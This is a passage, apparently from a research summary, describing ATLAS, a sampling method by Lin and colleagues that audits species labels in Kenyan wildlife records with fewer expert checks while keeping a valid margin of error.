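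Checking some groups more often would normally distort the estimate. ATLAS corrects for this by giving a surprising result more weight when its record was less likely to be selected. The estimate is then right on average even if the predictions are bad, and the auditor can stop at any time without invalidating the stated margin of error. Some checks also go to groups in proportion to their size, regardless of the predictions. Otherwise, a group with a predicted error rate of zero would get no checks, and any unsuspected errors in it would be missed.

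To estimate the error rate in the Kenyan records to within 2 percentage points, ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 814 when records were chosen at random. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021. For scores such as species diversity, choosing records instead of sampling them at random reduced the number of checks more, by 36% to 71%. A version that uses a statistical model, without the strict guarantee, estimated diversity to within 5% after a median of 250 checks.

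The savings shrink when the groups are similar in their likely errors. Lin and colleagues also treat the experts' labels as the truth. The stated margin of error therefore describes the labels the experts would give, and an animal they also misidentify is still counted as the wrong species.
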